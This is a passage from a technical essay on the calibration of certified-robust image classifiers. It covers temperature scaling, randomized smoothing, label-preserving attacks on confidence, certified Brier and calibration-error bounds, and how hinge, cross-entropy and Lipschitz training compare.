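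Computed bounds behave the same way. Dividing the logits has the same effect as dividing the last layer's weights and constants, and both interval bounds and the dual bound of Zügner and Günnemann scale in proportion to these. In a Lipschitz-bounded network, the certified radius stays the same, as the earlier example with logits ten times as large showed.

The cat classifier with doubled weights has the logits 6, 2 and 0. A temperature of 2 brings back the original 3, 1 and 0:

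| | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in "cat" | 98.0% | 84.4% |
| Margins over dog and fox | 4 and 6 | 2 and 3 |
| Worst-case margins, ε = 0.5 | 2.5 and 3 | 1.25 and 1.5 |
| Certified margins from separate bounds, ε = 0.5 | 1.5 and 1 | 0.75 and 0.5 |
| Certified radius from the Lipschitz constant | 0.61 | 0.61 |

If the classifier is right about 84% of such photographs, T = 2 removes its overconfidence without costing a single certificate.

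The usual way to find T is to minimize the negative log-likelihood on held-out data. Suppose that in a two-class problem every held-out prediction has a margin of 4, or 98% confidence, but only 90% of the predictions are right. The best margin is log 9 = 2.197, so T = 4/2.197 = 1.82. Chiron and colleagues prove that exactly one best T exists if the network misclassifies at least one held-out example and, on average, gives the correct class a higher logit than the mean over all classes. If the network made no errors, larger logits would always lower the loss, as they do on memorized training data.

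This weakens the case for preventing overconfidence through the loss. If the only problem with robust cross-entropy is that it makes all the logits too large, dividing them by a single number fitted after training can correct the average confidence, and the network keeps any additional certificates that loss produced.

After the correction, the target margin M no longer corresponds to the same probability. With one rival and T = 2, an input that just meets M = 2.197 has a confidence of 75% instead of 90%. A designer who plans to rescale should therefore choose M for its effect on training and certificates, and use T to calibrate the probabilities.

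Temperature scaling needs more care with randomized smoothing. When the smoothed classifier counts hard votes over noisy copies of the input, a temperature changes no votes, so it changes neither the certified radius nor the vote share. Anyone who reports the vote share as confidence has to correct it afterwards, for example with a curve fitted on held-out data, and keep the raw votes for the certificate. When the classifier instead averages softmax probabilities over the noisy copies, a temperature inside the average can change the prediction, so it has to be fixed before certification. Suppose a two-class network gives class A a margin of 5 on a third of the copies and −1 on the others. The average probability of A is 51% at T = 1 but 41% at T = 0.5, so the prediction switches to the other class.

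### What one temperature cannot repair

Temperature scaling gives inputs with the same logits the same confidence, even if the network is more accurate on some of them. Suppose a two-class network is 90% confident on two equally large groups of inputs and is right on all of the first group but only 60% of the second. The best temperature lowers both confidences to 80%. The ECE is then zero, because all predictions fall into the same bin and 80% of them are right. The mean squared difference between confidence and correctness, which Emde and colleagues call the top-label Brier score, is 0.16. It would be 0.12 with confidences of 100% and 60%, but no temperature can give the two groups different confidences.

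Robustness might help with this. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (Morosini, Gjika and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qin and colleagues found inputs close to a decision boundary more likely to be miscalibrated. Qin and colleagues responded by training with softer labels on such inputs. After training, one could similarly fit a separate correction for each range of certified radii, as long as it changes the reported confidence but not the predicted class.

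Temperature scaling does not remove certified errors at any temperature. In the example with 75 certificates, scaling could lower the mean confidence on certified inputs from 95% to 80%, which matches their accuracy, but the 15 errors would still have certificates.

A temperature can also increase an attacker's influence on confidence. In the earlier example, multiplying a network's logits by 10 raised the confidence of an input with a certified radius of 0.141 from 55% to 88%. With changes up to that radius, an attacker could at most lower the original confidence to 50% or raise it to 60%, and lower the rescaled confidence to 50% or raise it to 98%.

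### Attacks that keep the label

Emde and colleagues study attackers who use this freedom deliberately. In their example, a bank relies on a classifier's confidence to price loans. An attacker who shifts the confidence can make the bank underestimate its risks or charge uncompetitive rates, without changing the accuracy that the bank monitors. If the bank monitors calibration too, the attacker can trigger an alarm and have the system taken offline.

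Their attack searches for a change δ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; \eta\,\ell_{\text{CE}}(x+\delta,\,\omega) \quad \text{subject to an unchanged prediction}$$

Here ω is either the true or the predicted class, and η is 1 to lower that class's probability or −1 to raise it. The attack takes gradient steps and stops before the predicted class changes.

Attacks that lower the true class's probability can damage calibration the most, because they lower confidence in correct predictions and tend to raise it in wrong ones. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 2/255 per pixel value, such an attack increased calibration error from 3.7% to 47.2% for an ordinary network and from 9.0% to 11.6% for an adversarially trained one. On CIFAR-10, at 8/255, the error rose from 3.1% to 18.8% for the ordinary network and from 20.7% to 23.5% for the adversarially trained one. Error rose much less in the adversarially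 trained networks, but the one on CIFAR-10 still had the higher error under attack because it was so poorly calibrated to begin with.

An attacker who doesn't know the labels can target the predicted class instead. The earlier measurements showed that this attacker can make an ordinary network overconfident by raising its confidence, or underconfident by lowering it. Correcting for the two attacks would require opposite temperature adjustments.

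### Bounding calibration under attack

To limit such damage, Emde and colleagues start from a bound on each prediction's confidence. They use randomized smoothing, with the softmax probability averaged over noisy copies as the confidence z. Within a radius R, the basic bound is

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(z) - \frac{R}{\sigma}\right) \;\le\; z(x') \;\le\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(z) + \frac{R}{\sigma}\right)$$

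apart from a small allowance for the sampling error in z. At σ = 0.5 and R = 0.25, a confidence of 90% can move between 78% and 96%. A tighter version, which they use for most comparisons, takes account of how confidence is distributed over the noisy copies instead of using only its average.

The certified Brier score follows directly. For predictions whose class can't change, the worst case puts each correct prediction at its lower bound l and each error at its upper bound u:

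$$\text{certified Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\sum_{\text{correct}} (1-l_i)^2 + \sum_{\text{wrong}} u_i^2\Big)$$

In the example, a correct prediction's contribution grows from 0.01 to 0.047, and an error's grows from 0.81 to 0.93. At a radius of 0.25, the score roughly doubled for networks with little smoothing noise and rose by less than half for those with more.

The worst calibration error is harder to find, because gaps within a bin can cancel. For example, a bin that covers 50% to 100% might hold one correct and one wrong prediction, each with a confidence that can vary between 60% and 80%. The Brier score is worst when the correct one is at 60% and the wrong one is at 80%, which gives an ECE of 0.2. The ECE rises to 0.3 when both are at 80%. Emde and colleagues therefore have to choose a confidence and a bin for every prediction at once. They write this as a mixed-integer program and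 solve it approximately with the ADMM algorithm, which runs within minutes.

The result is called the approximate certified calibration error. The solver may miss the worst combination, and the reported value would then understate the worst-case error, so it is not a guaranteed upper bound. ADMM did find values up to about 20 percentage points higher than two simpler methods. The certified Brier score does not have this problem, so it is safer to report. Both scores cover only predictions certified at the given radius.

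Emde and colleagues also fine-tuned networks on attacks that maximize the Brier score or the calibration error. The table shows the lowest approximate certified calibration error, in percent, among CIFAR-10 models whose certified accuracy is close to the best.

| Radius | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy of the models compared | 83–86 | 74–78 | 56–59 | 35–38 |
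| Adversarial training | 10.9 | 27.8 | 49.3 | 56.4 |
| Further adversarial training | 10.0 | 27.2 | 42.7 | 51.7 |
| Fine-tuning on Brier attacks | 10.0 | 27.1 | 41.3 | 52.1 |
| Fine-tuning on calibration-error attacks | 10.1 | 27.2 | 42.2 | 47.1 |

The headline comparison is with the first of the four training methods, for which there were far fewer models to choose from. The second method had the same tuning grid as the Brier attacks, so it is the fairer baseline. Compared with it, the calibration attacks give almost no improvement up to a radius of 0.5, and half of the improvement at a radius of 1 comes from further ordinary training. On ImageNet, the gains were only one or two points.

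At small radii, networks with higher certified accuracy also had better certified calibration, but at large radii they had worse. Large certificates require large gaps between the top two classes. Emde and colleagues suspect that these gaps cause overconfidence, but they leave the cause open.

Overconfidence can hardly be the whole explanation, because it can't exceed the share of wrong predictions, even when every confidence is 100%. Unless most certified predictions at a radius of 1 were wrong, a worst-case error of 56% must come largely from correct predictions whose confidence an attacker could lower. The noise level may also contribute. Under the basic bound, an attacker at that distance can push a confidence of 98% down to 52% if σ = 0.5, but only to 85% if σ = 1. The less noisy networks often had more certificates at that radius, so their wider confidence bounds may explain some of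 the apparent conflict between certificates and calibration.

### What has been measured in robust networks

No published experiment seems to compare the calibration of the same certified network trained with a hinge-type loss and with cross-entropy. Zhang and colleagues trained one architecture with both kinds of loss, but compared only accuracy and certificates. Measuring calibration in the same comparison would require little more than the networks' logits and a held-out set. It would have to include temperature scaling, because the raw softmax of a distance network depends on an arbitrary scale.

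The closest measurements on certified networks come from Chiron and colleagues, who trained Lipschitz-bounded versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They trained every network with cross-entropy on clean logits, so the results don't cover robust cross-entropy either. The figures are percentages, averaged over three runs without temperature scaling.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Mean confidence minus accuracy | ECE |
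|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1 | 63.1 | 55.9 | −23.0 | 23.0 |
| Constant 4 | 78.2 | 62.1 | −13.5 | 13.5 |
| Constant 16 | 85.5 | 47.2 | −3.2 | 3.2 |
| Constant 32 | 86.7 | 30.8 | +1.5 | 1.6 |
| Constant 128 | 88.6 | 0.8 | +5.5 | 5.5 |
| LiST, offset 0 | 86.6 | 34.5 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| LiST, offset 3 | 76.9 | 63.1 | +0.1 | 1.2 |

The fixed-constant network with the most certificates was underconfident by 13 points, and the clearly overconfident one had almost no certificates. In this series, a designer would have more reason to worry about underconfidence than overconfidence.

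After each pass through the data, LiST (Lipschitz Scaling Training) fits a temperature on a tenth of the training images and divides the allowed Lipschitz constant by it. This tightens the constraint if the network is overconfident and loosens it if the network is underconfident, until the best temperature is 1. On CIFAR-10, starting values from 0.01 to 10 all led to a constant of about 35. An offset in the loss, like Prach and Lampert's, then increases the number of certificates.

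The two LiST networks are well calibrated without later correction, but the networks they are compared with were not corrected either. LiST with an offset of 3 roughly matches the network with a constant of 4 in clean and certified accuracy. A single temperature could probably remove most of the latter's underconfidence and would keep its 62.1%. The certified accuracy of LiST without an offset is uncertain, because a second table in the same paper gives about 26% instead of 34.5% for what appears to be the same setting.

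Measurements on adversarially trained networks are only indirect evidence, because these networks have no certificates. The measured errors also differ in direction. Emde and colleagues' networks were underconfident on balance. Chiron and colleagues' adversarially trained network was overconfident by 7.6 points, compared with 4.7 points for their ordinary network. Its mean confidence was lower (94.6% against 97.7%), but its accuracy was lower by about twice as much (87.0% against 93.0%). So lower confidence doesn't prove better calibration, and the training method alone doesn't determine whether a network is overconfident or underconfident.

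Losses with a finite target have been tested on ordinary networks, so the results are again indirect evidence for a robust hinge. Label smoothing, which mixes a little of every other class into each label, turned the ordinary network's overconfidence of 4.7 points into an underconfidence of 4.8 points. Focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently, reduced the overconfidence to 1.6 points. Neither method made the network robust, and its accuracy under a standard set of attacks stayed below 1%.

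Unlike a hinge, the square loss also penalizes scores above the target. *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers* (2021) reports an ECE of 0.010 with this loss and 0.028 with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10, and 0.068 and 0.094 on CIFAR-100. Morosini and colleagues, however, found systematic underconfidence after training with squared errors. The difference may lie in how each study converts scores into probabilities. If the targets are 1 for the correct class and 0 for nine others, a softmax gives the correct class only 23% confidence even when the scores match the targets exactly. A finite target does not guarantee good calibration when its scale is not tied to probabilities.

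Morosini and colleagues also provide the best support for the worry about large margins. They trained small networks on CIFAR-10 with several optimizers, and one of these, Muon, produced unusually large margins on the training images. Calibration error fell to almost zero on those images, but the network became severely overconfident on test images. They also designed a loss that targets small worst-case margins, and report that it improved calibration on test data, most of all with Muon. This fits Zügner and Günnemann's argument, but the networks had no certificates, and the large margins came from the optimizer, since the cross-entropy loss was the same for every optimizer.

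Morosini and colleagues derive an upper bound on the ECE from worst-case margins, which might seem to make larger margins safe:

$$\text{ECE} \;\le\; (K-1)\;\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-m^{\text{worst}}}\big]$$

with $m^{\text{worst}}$ the worst-case margin of the true class over its closest rival. Every misclassified input has a negative margin and contributes more than 1 to the average. With ten classes and an error rate above 11%, the bound exceeds 100% and is uninformative. It can explain low calibration error on memorized training data, but it can't replace a measurement on test data.

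### Trade-offs that remain after rescaling

The same number has very different effects inside the training loss and after training. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) examines networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 whose logits are multiplied by τ before the cross-entropy. For two classes and small τ, the loss is approximately

$$\log\big(1+e^{-\tau m}\big) \approx \log 2 - \frac{\tau m}{2}$$

so training simply maximizes the average margin, which favors large certificates at the expense of hard inputs. A large τ concentrates the loss on inputs near the boundary or on the wrong side of it, and raises accuracy. The threshold of a hinge loss offers a similar choice between accuracy and robustness. *LipSSD* (2026) uses the same parameter to control this trade-off in a network that locates objects in images.

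Chiron and colleagues' network with a constant of 1 was best calibrated when they multiplied its logits by about 1.85 after training, which left its certified accuracy unchanged at 55.9%. Getting good calibration by training with a larger constant required a value of about 32, which raised clean accuracy by 24 points and lowered certified accuracy by 25. Only training with the larger constant involves a trade-off, because it changes which inputs the network classifies correctly and how far they lie from the boundary.

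Saving capacity, Lai and colleagues' reason for a cap, belongs here too, because rescaling cannot move margin from one image to another.

Regularization also affects calibration. When Chiron and colleagues reduced the training set from 50,000 images to 1,000, the constant at which LiST settled fell from 34.7 to 5.2. They attribute this to a simpler task. Another possible reason is that a network memorizes a small training set sooner and, under a looser constraint, becomes overconfident on new images. If so, a tighter constraint would improve calibration by limiting memorization, and a hinge could conceivably do the same if it stops rewarding larger margins early enough.

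Zügner and Günnemann's networks were less robust to larger attacks with the hinge, and this is also a real difference, because changing the temperature cannot remove it.

However, if two losses give the same certificates and their networks' logits differ only in scale, rescaling the logits can remove the difference in confidence. A separate temperature should therefore be fitted for each network on the same held-out data before their log-likelihoods and Brier scores are compared. If a hinge still scored better at equal certified accuracy, it would have improved something that rescaling cannot.
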